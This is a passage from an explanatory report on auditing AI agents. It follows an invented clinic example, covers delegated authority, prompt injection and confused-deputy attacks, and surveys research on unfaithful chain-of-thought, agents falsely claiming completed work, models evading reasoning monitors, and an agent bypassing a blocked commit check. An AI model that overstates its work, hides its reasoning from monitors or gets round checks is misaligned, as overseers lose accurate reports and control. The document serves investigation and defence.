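Token exchange does not guarantee that authority shrinks with each delegation. Jones and colleagues mention that the new token might have a narrower scope, but they leave such requirements to each deployment. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path over several exchanges. It proposes six alternatives, some of which disclose only part of the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify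 actors, so a reader may be unable to tell an AI agent from an ordinary program. Both 2026 documents are Internet-Drafts, not finished standards.

### Rebuilding the authority in force at one moment

A token shows what its issuer granted, but someone may have changed or withdrawn the permission since. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat authorization as a state that changes over time, and their draft has two types of record. A delegation record identifies who gave authority, who received it, its scope and any limits, such as an expiry time. An authorization-transition record contains the permissions before and after a change, the event that triggered the change and the actor responsible. The change can be a first grant, an approval, a narrowing, a revocation or an expiry.

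The clinic might have these records for the day of the move. The details are invented.

| Time | Type of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | Authorization transition | IT staff give the agent the four rights in A₁ until 18:00 |
| 09:14:15 | Delegation | The agent gives the sub-agent the three rights in A₂ until 09:44:15 |
| 18:00:00 | Authorization transition | The agent's rights expire |

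To find the sub-agent's authority at 09:14:21, an investigator applies every record up to that time in order. The agent received four rights at 08:00 and passed on three of them at 09:14:15, so the delegation satisfies the subset rule. Neither grant had expired, so G(t) includes the right to change the calendar. The 18:00 record doesn't affect this result because it came later. Someone who checked only the agent's current permissions the next morning would find none and might wrongly conclude that it had never had any.

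The investigator then needs the policy in force that morning, which required approval for the move. A staff approval would appear as another authorization transition, but the sequence contains none before the move. If someone had approved the move at 09:20, the records would show that the approval came six minutes late.

This conclusion assumes that the approval system records every approval. If staff sometimes approve moves by calling across the front desk, a missing record is weak evidence that nobody approved the move. The clinic could avoid this uncertainty by accepting only approvals that staff enter in a system the agent cannot write to.

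The sample records in the draft share a trace identifier. If an auditor treated them as one run, such a check would find two discrepancies. The agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the only approval that adds permission to write to the calendar comes at 10:02. At 10:01 the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send e-mail, although no record shows that the agent had this permission itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer the samples only to illustrate the format, but in a real log either discrepancy would need an explanation.

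The late approval in those samples also shows that an agent's authority may grow over time if a user widens its grant. The agent cannot widen the grant itself. Such growth is consistent with the subset rule, which compares the rights of two parties at the same moment.

### Making delegation verifiable to outsiders

Outside services also need a way to check an agent's authority when it contacts them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions.

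In their design, a user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation, which uses three tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and so ties the grant to one person and one agent. The delegation token can also contain the scope of the delegation, an expiry time and an address where a service can check whether it has been revoked.

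South and colleagues use the example of a physician's AI assistant that can process only text to show the value of describing the agent in its credentials. The assistant logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, so the portal treats it as having a physician's full capabilities and gives it access to every record, including a video assessment. The assistant produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard warning about unused information. If the credentials had stated that the assistant could process only text, the portal could have flagged the case for human review.

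Verifiable grants are also useful for legal reasons. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider believes the agent had authority to perform, even if the principal never granted that authority. South and colleagues consider the future application of such doctrines to AI agents uncertain, and argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances. This would help a company whose software checks tokens more than it would help Mr B, who received only an e-mail. The clinic may be responsible to him for the move even if it can prove that its agent broke the rules.

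Late in 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* still described such schemes as proposals. Official guidance is also incomplete. On 5 February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, about a possible demonstration project. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

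On 27 October, staff from NIST and the research organisation MITRE followed it with ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, so the clinic cannot yet buy a system that follows a finished NIST design.

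### Signed mandates for payments

Payments allow a more exact record of what the principal meant. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may make the purchase, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. A hash ties both mandates to one checkout signed by the merchant, so an agent cannot use them for a different basket.

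If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it on a screen that may not depend on a language model. If the user will be absent, they approve an open mandate in advance. This mandate sets limits on the purchase and includes the agent's public key so that no other agent can use it. The agent later assembles a purchase and signs a closed mandate with its key. The merchant checks the purchase against each of the user's limits.

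These checks must run in deterministic code even if the merchant uses an AI agent. The merchant and payment processor return receipts that show whether they accepted the mandates. In a dispute, the parties can verify the mandates and receipts together and use them as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

In the earlier example, a user asked for a cheap flight and got a business-class ticket that could not be cancelled. With an open mandate, the user could have set a maximum price, and the airline would have had to reject a more expensive fare. A requirement that the ticket be cancellable would work only if someone had defined that type of limit and a way to check it. However, three agents passed the request along, and version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

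According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Google released version 0.2 of the protocol on 28 April 2026, adding payments in the user's absence. Google has also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, hoping that more companies will adopt it.

Appointments could have mandates too. The receptionist might sign a statement that the agent may move provisional appointments this week to make room for Ms A, and the calendar could reject any other change. This would take more work than a price limit, because the clinic would have to define the terms in a form that its calendar software could check.

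### How the chain breaks

The simplest failure is the use of a shared or borrowed credential, which hides who acted even when the log is accurate. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST warned in August 2026 that early users of agents were returning to credential sharing, long-lived tokens and overly broad access, practices that security specialists had spent decades trying to eliminate.

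Separate credentials do not prevent the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks the authority for an action gets a program that has it to act for them. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, which describes a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory contained the billing file. A user who had no right to change that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission but not the user's.

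The clinic's agent could become a confused deputy if a patient wrote in the online booking form that the clinic should move whoever had the Thursday slot. The patient has no right to change another person's appointment, but the agent's credential allows it. In the formula for effective authority, the mistake is in P(t). The system used the receptionist's rights as the limit when it should have used the patient's, because the request came from the patient. This mistake would not be visible in the token, which would correctly list the receptionist, the agent and the sub-agent but omit the patient whose text caused the move.

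Language models are especially prone to this failure because instructions and documents reach them as text in the same input. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, which is text written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Messages from other agents create the same risk. If one agent tells another that staff have approved a move, that message is not an approval. SAGA, one of the systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request, so permission to send a message does not give the sender authority over what the recipient does.

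No single control is enough to stop a confused deputy. According to Biometric Update, NIST's approach combines explicit delegation, minimal permissions, a policy kept separate from the agent's choices, and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement. Infosecurity Magazine also recommends recording where each important input came from, when the agent retrieved it and whether it influenced a decision. With such a record, the clinic could at least discover that the instruction to move the Thursday patient came from a booking form.

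Official definitions can also obscure who authorized an action. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for handling incidents when companies train and evaluate AI agents. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, the document counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed and so excludes them from its definition of a control incident. That classification would mislead anyone tracing authority, because the instruction came from someone who had no right to give it. The co-founder also criticises the document for omitting OAuth grants and tokens from the records to monitor, although they are evidence that the agent does not write.

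Authority can also end before the credential expires. Jones and colleagues explain that token exchange is a one-time event that does not create a tight link between the old token and the new one. Some systems may pass on a revocation, but the standard does not require them to. Suppose the clinic had revoked the agent's rights at 09:14:18, three seconds after the delegation. The sub-agent's token could have kept working until 09:44:15. An account of an action in that half hour should distinguish the time the clinic withdrew the authority from the time the calendar stopped accepting the token.

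Short-lived tokens reduce this gap, and an example in the token exchange standard is valid for only one minute. *Provable Authority* (2026) goes further and proposes checking an agent's authority every time someone relies on it. The check uses the same versioned record that governs the organisation's human delegates, and if it succeeds, it produces a single-use credential. This closely matches the definition of effective authority, since it considers the rights and limits that apply at the moment of action. Because each check depends on the record, agents cannot act when it is unavailable.

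Revocation is more complicated if several people share an agent. VERA, another system in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, represents the delegations as a graph and revokes individual links. A shared agent remains accessible as long as one independent path of authorization is valid. If one receptionist lost her rights, the agent could continue to work for her colleague. An investigator would then need to know whose authority the agent had used for each action, which could not be inferred from its continued access.

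### Should a separate system decide?

Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a separate policy layer make and record each authorization decision, which would have worked well in the clinic. Software between the sub-agent and the calendar could have checked whether Mr B's appointment was confirmed and, if so, looked for staff approval of that particular move. It would have found none and refused the request. It would also have logged the policy version and the inputs to the decision, so an investigator would not have had to work them out.

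The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it still works when the model makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates the model. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too unreliable to be the only control, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. Permissions enforced by conventional software limit the damage whatever the model outputs.

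The main objection is that scopes cannot express purpose. Permission to change the calendar allows an agent to make room for a sick patient, but also to do a favour for a friend. South and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They distinguish resource scoping, which limits the data and tools an agent may use, from task scoping, which limits what it may do with them. Formal permission languages suit resources, which people can list, much better than open-ended tasks. Policies written in these languages can also become long and need changes for each new system.

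An agent can also combine permitted steps into an action that nobody permitted. The clinic's agent may read patient notes and may send e-mails, but it should not read that Ms A is ill and then e-mail this to Mr B. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of each session so that it can reject prohibited combinations, though someone still has to anticipate and prohibit them.

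South and colleagues suggest that a model translate a user's wishes into formal permissions, which the user then reviews. For example, a user might ask for access to all folders about a project except the financial ones, and the model would list the folders. This makes permissions easier to write, but users may miss a translation error, especially in a long policy. An attacker could also try to influence the translation.

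An agent can also ask a person whenever the rules do not settle a case. If the requests are frequent, people may start to approve them without reading them. A receptionist who approved forty moves in a morning would leave forty valid approval records, but they would be weak evidence that she had considered Mr B.

The objection is correct about purpose, but it does not justify leaving the decision to the model. A model that judges whether an action serves the user's purpose can be manipulated in the same way that makes the separate check necessary. Many rules that seem to require judgement are also simple conditions. The rule broken in the clinic depended on an appointment's status and whether an approval existed, and conventional software can check both.

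The separate system should therefore enforce whatever people can state as a condition, and store the principal's original request with each decision. This would let someone later compare what the receptionist asked for with what the agent did, without giving the agent any extra permission. If the agent had moved Mr B for a reason unrelated to Ms A, every permission check could still have given the same result.

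## How far the agent's stated reasons can be trusted

A model writes about its reasons at several points, so the agent's own text is the obvious place to look for why it moved Mr B. How far each statement can be trusted depends largely on when the model wrote it.

### Reasons given before, at the end of and after the work

| Statement | When the model writes it | Invented example from the clinic |
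|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Before the action | "Ms A is urgent. Thursday at 10:00 is long enough for her." |
| Closing summary | When the task ends | "Ms A is booked for Thursday. I made one small change to the schedule." |
| Answer to a later question | When someone asks | "I moved Mr B because his visit was routine." |

The chain of thought is the best evidence of the three because the model reads it when writing the tool call and can be influenced by it. But anything else in the model's input can also influence the call, even if it doesn't appear in the reasoning.

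Delegation creates a simpler gap in the stated reasons. The clinic's sub-agent had no access to patient notes, so it could mention that Ms A's case was urgent only if the agent had told it. An investigator who read only the sub-agent's transcript might find a sensible reason for choosing Thursday but not learn why anybody was moved.

Even when the reasoning is complete, the decision may not follow from it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carry out the decisions they state but fail to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning. The clinic's agent might write that confirmed appointments need approval and then decide to move one anyway. Such findings depend heavily on method. In this paper, the measured rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers searched the text for the last matching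 phrase or had the agent mark its decision with an explicit tag.

An agent writes its closing summary for a reader, and even an honest summary leaves things out. The model may also have learned in training that reporting success earns a better score than reporting failure.

An answer to a later question is further from the event, because the model composes it from the stored transcript, or whatever part the software supplies, much as an outside reader would. If the clinic asks a week later, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the new one would be explaining a decision it did not make. Even the original model can be wrong about what influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models stated that they saw no hints in a question, although the hints had demonstrably affected their answers.

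### Why users often see only a summary

For many of their newest models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. One reason is that competitors could use the original text to train their own models. Another is that a model trained to make its reasoning look presentable may learn to leave out whatever looks bad, so a developer that wants to monitor the raw text has a reason to leave it unpolished and keep it from users. OpenAI cited both reasons when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

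The summary is also model output, and it can omit details from the original. If the clinic's transcript holds only summaries and they don't mention Ms A's note, that is weak evidence that the agent ignored it. The clinic would have to ask its supplier whether the original text still exists.

### The hint test

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, but researchers can plant one. In a hint test, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and count how often its reasoning acknowledges the cue:

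faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all switched answers

Suppose a cue changes 40 out of 100 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 10 of those 40. The acknowledgment rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. This calculation excludes the 60 unchanged answers because the cue had no visible effect on them.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. In others, a supposed expert suggested an answer. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on this literature, explains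 that the compared prompts differ only in the biasing feature, so the reasoning text alone cannot account for the difference in the answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Its researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young gives the main results in *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length and apparent thoroughness are not signs of faithfulness. In a related experiment, models that learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

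Young then ran the six hints on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, and training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Across models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion, but only 35.5% when it encouraged consistency with an earlier answer.

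In a keyword count from the same study, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of the answers that users would read did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. That may be too strong, since answers are much shorter than the reasoning texts and leave out many things. Either way, the explanation in the answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning when investigators reconstruct why an agent acted.

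These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A difference of that size between two studies could therefore come from the classification method rather than the models.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside artificial tests with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and defend each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length did better in these tests but were not entirely faithful.

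### Cues that arrive through tools

In most hint tests, the cue is in the user's message. An agent also takes in e-mails, files and database entries through its tools, which is how the note about Ms A reached the clinic's agent. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the cue's location affects how faithfully a model states its reasons.

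The researchers asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt included evidence of the user's preference, for instance that the user was politically conservative. This evidence was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as e-mails or browser history, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as a tool result. The researchers counted a case only if the model took no firm side when it answered without this evidence.

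Their measure is stricter than a mention of the cue. The reasoning must state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Let F be the share of answers that follow the cue, and V the share of those answers whose reasoning states this decision. The share of all cases in which the model follows the cue silently is then

U = F(1 − V)

With made-up numbers, suppose the model follows the cue half the time wherever it appears, so F = 0.5. If V is 0.8 for cues in the user's message, U is 0.10. If V is 0.3 for cues in tool results, U is 0.35, even though the model follows those cues no more often.

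All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message, and the difference in V ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results for only seven of them, in some cases mainly because their reporting of cues in user messages got worse. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

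The test differs from real agent work because the researchers wrote the tool calls and the models gave opinions instead of taking actions. Another language model judged the reasoning, and a second judge gave higher values of V for every model, although it confirmed the main pattern. The result is still directly relevant to the clinic, because the note about Ms A might have determined the agent's decision even if the agent's reasoning did not mention it. This is more likely if the note contained only test results from which the agent had to infer that her case was urgent.

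### False reports of completed work

A hint test is about influences on a decision. Closing summaries also contain claims about actions, and investigators can check these against the transcript.

The problem attracted attention in April 2025, when the research organisation Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it claimed actions it had never taken. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that OpenAI attributed these false claims to training graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. Developers now audit for this behaviour themselves. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims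 from sub-agents without verifying them.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* reports 1,140 runs of file-review tests. The tests were lenient, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it had entered the agent's input. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had and had not opened. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the report falsely claimed a full review, while another 27.5% did not disclose the gap and 19.6% admitted it.

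The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether the false claims mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Instructing agents to use sub-agents increased the number of files read but did not make the reports more honest. Depending on the model, agents failed to disclose that the review was incomplete in 83% to 100% of the delegated reviews that remained so. These results come from five demanding scenarios designed to stress thorough review, so the rates do not carry over to short, simple tasks.

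*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a lower but still substantial figure in real work. Of 435 sampled reports that coding agents had given to developers, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the preceding conversation and tool records supported. One author compared each claim with those records, and another verified the result. A claim did not count as unfaithful merely because it was untested.

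The researchers separately classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had done real work but overstated what it had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", when the healthy result came from the previous version. A quick check could have seemed to confirm either report, because it would have found a real push in the first case and a real healthy result in the second.

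In 25 of the claims about causes, the agent presented a guess as an established explanation. For example, one agent was trying to find out why an audio player was silent. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound, and the agent stated as fact in its final report that this component carried no audio. Something similar could happen at the clinic if the sub-agent wrote that Mr B's visit was probably routine and the agent told the receptionist that it was routine.

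Software can do much of this checking. The same researchers built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that uses their list of common errors to check each claim in a report against the earlier records, so its reliability is limited by theirs. On 409 reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

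When agents' reports are wrong, they tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agents had received. All nine reports that contradicted this record claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted it. The numbers are small, but an investigator can probably give more weight to an agent's admission of failure than to its claim of success.

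*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* offers two possible explanations for why agents report work they have not done. The people or models that grade work in training may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing report of it, in which case training rewards convincing reports whether or not the work was done. Alternatively, training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then have included no false reports to penalize, and agents would start making them only when real tasks became long or tedious. The researchers did not test either explanation.

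### When incomplete reasoning is still informative

Several writers reply that hint tests make reasoning text look less useful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information nudges choices within the reasoning, which can still look plausible. Such nudges may produce some harmful behaviour, but the essay argues that they cannot support complex scheming.

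METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that a model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down. If following the hint takes a long calculation, the model may need to write out the steps, where a reader can see them. Reasoning text should therefore be most informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

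Researchers call this weaker property monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect a particular behaviour by reading the text. A chain of thought can omit many influences and still reveal a plan to break into a server. The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on such text.

The argument is sound for elaborate behaviour, but it doesn't help the clinic much, because choosing one of several appointments to move is easy enough that a model could do it without written reasoning. If the agent had rearranged forty appointments among five doctors, its reasoning would probably have had to show more of the plan. The tests by Gema and colleagues also required little calculation. When the cue had come from a tool, the stronger of their two automated monitors did not detectably benefit from access to the reasoning.

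Chain-of-thought monitorability may also decline as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. According to Gizmodo's report on the release, a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors had already called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

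OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is consistent with METR's argument, but the risk would still apply to simple actions such as the clinic's.

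A model's design can also reduce how much of its reasoning it needs to write out. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. Safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

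Developers can also make a stated reason more reliable by having ordinary software act on it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether models' final answers followed from their intermediate structures, and found a substantial gap between the two when the model handled every step itself. When the model passed the structure to a tool, the gap nearly disappeared across eight models and four datasets, although it remained for some small models. The clinic could require the agent to enter a reason such as "urgent patient" in a fixed field, and have the calendar limit the appointments it offers based on that entry. The entry would then help cause the move, though the agent could still have chosen it for a reason it did not state.

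### Training models to admit faults

If models learned to overstate their success in training, a different kind of training might teach them to disclose failure. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method it calls confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Graders reward the report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task loses no reward by admitting it. OpenAI found that its model often admitted faults that its main answer had concealed, and that training made it modestly better at doing so.

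A confession can reveal only faults that the model can recognise. If nobody had given the clinic's agent the approval rule, the agent would not mention breaking it, even in an honest confession. Confessions also do not prevent faults. If the agent admitted that it moved Mr B without approval, the admission would not explain why it chose him.

Earlier training for honest reports did not stop models from overstating their work in long file reviews. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* says OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, yet they falsely claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Counting reports that left out the gap, 93.6% were misleading. These results don't show that the training failed, because nobody knows how the models would have done without it.

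Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that, of the techniques it tested for making models more honest, the best were training on general examples of honest behaviour and using prompts that encourage honesty. A model that is honest in this sense does not state what it believes to be false, but it may still not know what caused its own behaviour.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) show a model its own earlier response and ask whether a specific change to the prompt would have changed that response. They then make the change and run the model repeatedly to check the answer. In one case, a model had invented a file name for a tool call. The researchers traced this to an instruction to reply with "NO other text", because without the instruction the model pointed out that the file was missing.

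Training on such questions made models substantially better at predicting their own behaviour, including in hint tests left out of the training. Training them to write open explanations gave mixed results. This matters because an investigator would usually want to ask why the agent moved Mr B, not merely whether it would have moved him without the note. A model could also predict its behaviour correctly because it has learned what usually influences models like it, and Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect.

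### People misreport their reasons too

People are also unreliable about their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior by judging which causes seem plausible, as an observer would.

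One could object that it is unfair to demand more of an agent than of a person. If the receptionist had moved Mr B herself, the clinic would have asked her why and probably accepted her answer, although she might have been as mistaken as the shoppers.

The comparison is a good reason not to treat every omission as deception, since an agent whose chain of thought leaves out a cue may be no more dishonest than the shoppers were. It is a weaker reason to accept an agent's explanation without checking it. An organisation that relies on an employee's word usually knows something about her record, and she can lose her job for lying. She may also remember things that no log contains, such as a telephone call from Ms A's doctor. An agent that answers a later question from its transcript has no such memories to add.

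The agent's habits can also affect more people than one person's habits would. A receptionist who tends to move the patients who complain least affects only those at her front desk, but a model with the same tendency could affect patients at every clinic that uses it, and each clinic would receive an equally fluent explanation.

An agent is easier to investigate than a person in one respect, because it can repeat a choice with no memory of having made it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not do this, so they needed a group of them to find the effect of position. The clinic can give its agent the stored input again, with the note about Ms A removed, and see whether Mr B keeps his appointment.

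## Testing reasons by rerunning the agent and reading its internals

Removing the urgent note and rerunning the agent is an example of counterfactual replay. The hint test applies the same logic to a cue that researchers planted, whereas the note was part of the real run.

### Repeating the choice

The clinic's IT staff start the rerun just after the agent read the note, before it delegated the task. Besides the stored input, model version and settings, they need copies of the calendar, patient records and mail system as they stood that morning. If they used the real systems, each rerun could move a real patient's appointment.

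They then prepare a second version without the note. They must delete the note from the agent's input and also from the copied patient records, where the agent could read it again. They run both versions many times because the model chooses its words partly at random. The staff should decide beforehand what to count, in this case whether Mr B's appointment has moved in the copied calendar by the end of the run.

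Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent moves him in 46 of 50 runs with the note and in 9 of 50 without it. The difference is 0.92 − 0.18 = 0.74, which estimates the note's causal contribution as Hu and colleagues define it. The 95% interval is

0.74 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 50 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 50) = 0.74 ± 0.13

or about 0.61 to 0.87, so luck is not a plausible explanation. With only five runs of each version, the margin would be about three times as wide.

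The clinic needs the runs with the note, even though it already knows that the agent moved Mr B, because the original move might have been a rare choice and restarting an agent can itself change what it does. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this comparison to test how well models diagnose failed runs. Agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer. When one fails, another model reads the run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every earlier tool result matches the original byte for byte, and lets the agent continue from the replacement action five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

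The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis point out that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause of the failure, since a later action may make up for an early mistake. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule that counts a step as responsible for a failure if any of several proposed replacements leads to success. Under that rule, a harmless step could look responsible if the agent happened to succeed on a second try.

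### A tendency and a single occasion

The reruns show that the note makes this agent much more likely to move Mr B in this context. Because the agent sometimes moved him without the note, the reruns cannot show that the note caused the original move.

The measured rates do limit how likely it is that the note made the difference that day. Suppose the rates are exact, and imagine 100 equally likely sets of random choices, of which 92 lead to the move with the note and 18 without it. At least 10 sets must lead to the move in both versions, because 92 + 18 is 10 more than 100, and at most 18 can. So between 74 and 82 of the 92 sets that lead to the move with the note would not have led to it without the note. If the original run was typical, the probability that the note made the difference is between 74/92 and 82/92, or about 80% to 89%. The uncertainty in the measured rates makes the true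 range wider.

Investigators could narrow this range by using the same random choices in both versions. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that this is hard with language models because the texts soon diverge, and the same random number then no longer applies to the same decision.

Even a large effect doesn't show why the note mattered. The agent may have weighed Ms A's medical need, or it may have reacted to the word "urgent" wherever it appeared. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends deriving several predictions from each possible explanation and testing them, which it calls "model forensics". In one of its cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a change to a software library, but a check blocked the commit because of existing errors in the library. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer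 errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work.

The researchers also tested whether the model would conceal its shortcuts. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was never more likely to choose the narrow option after taking a shortcut. They concluded that the model really was avoiding work but found no substantial evidence of deliberate misconduct, and they warned that it might have recognised the test. The clinic could similarly vary the note from "urgent" to "soon" to "routine" and see whether the rate of moves falls as the stated urgency does.

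### When either of two causes would be enough

Removing one element at a time can fail completely. Suppose the receptionist's request had also carried a priority flag, and the reruns gave these results:

| What the agent sees | Runs in which Mr B is moved |
|---|---|
| Note and flag | 46 of 50 |
| Note only | 46 of 50 |
| Flag only | 46 of 50 |
| Neither | 9 of 50 |

Removing the note alone changes nothing, and neither does removing the flag alone, so the clinic might conclude that neither mattered. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A factor can appear to have no effect until investigators remove another factor with it, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists this among the common errors in this work. Investigators can avoid it by testing combinations of elements, but the number of combinations doubles with each added element and reaches 1,024 with ten.

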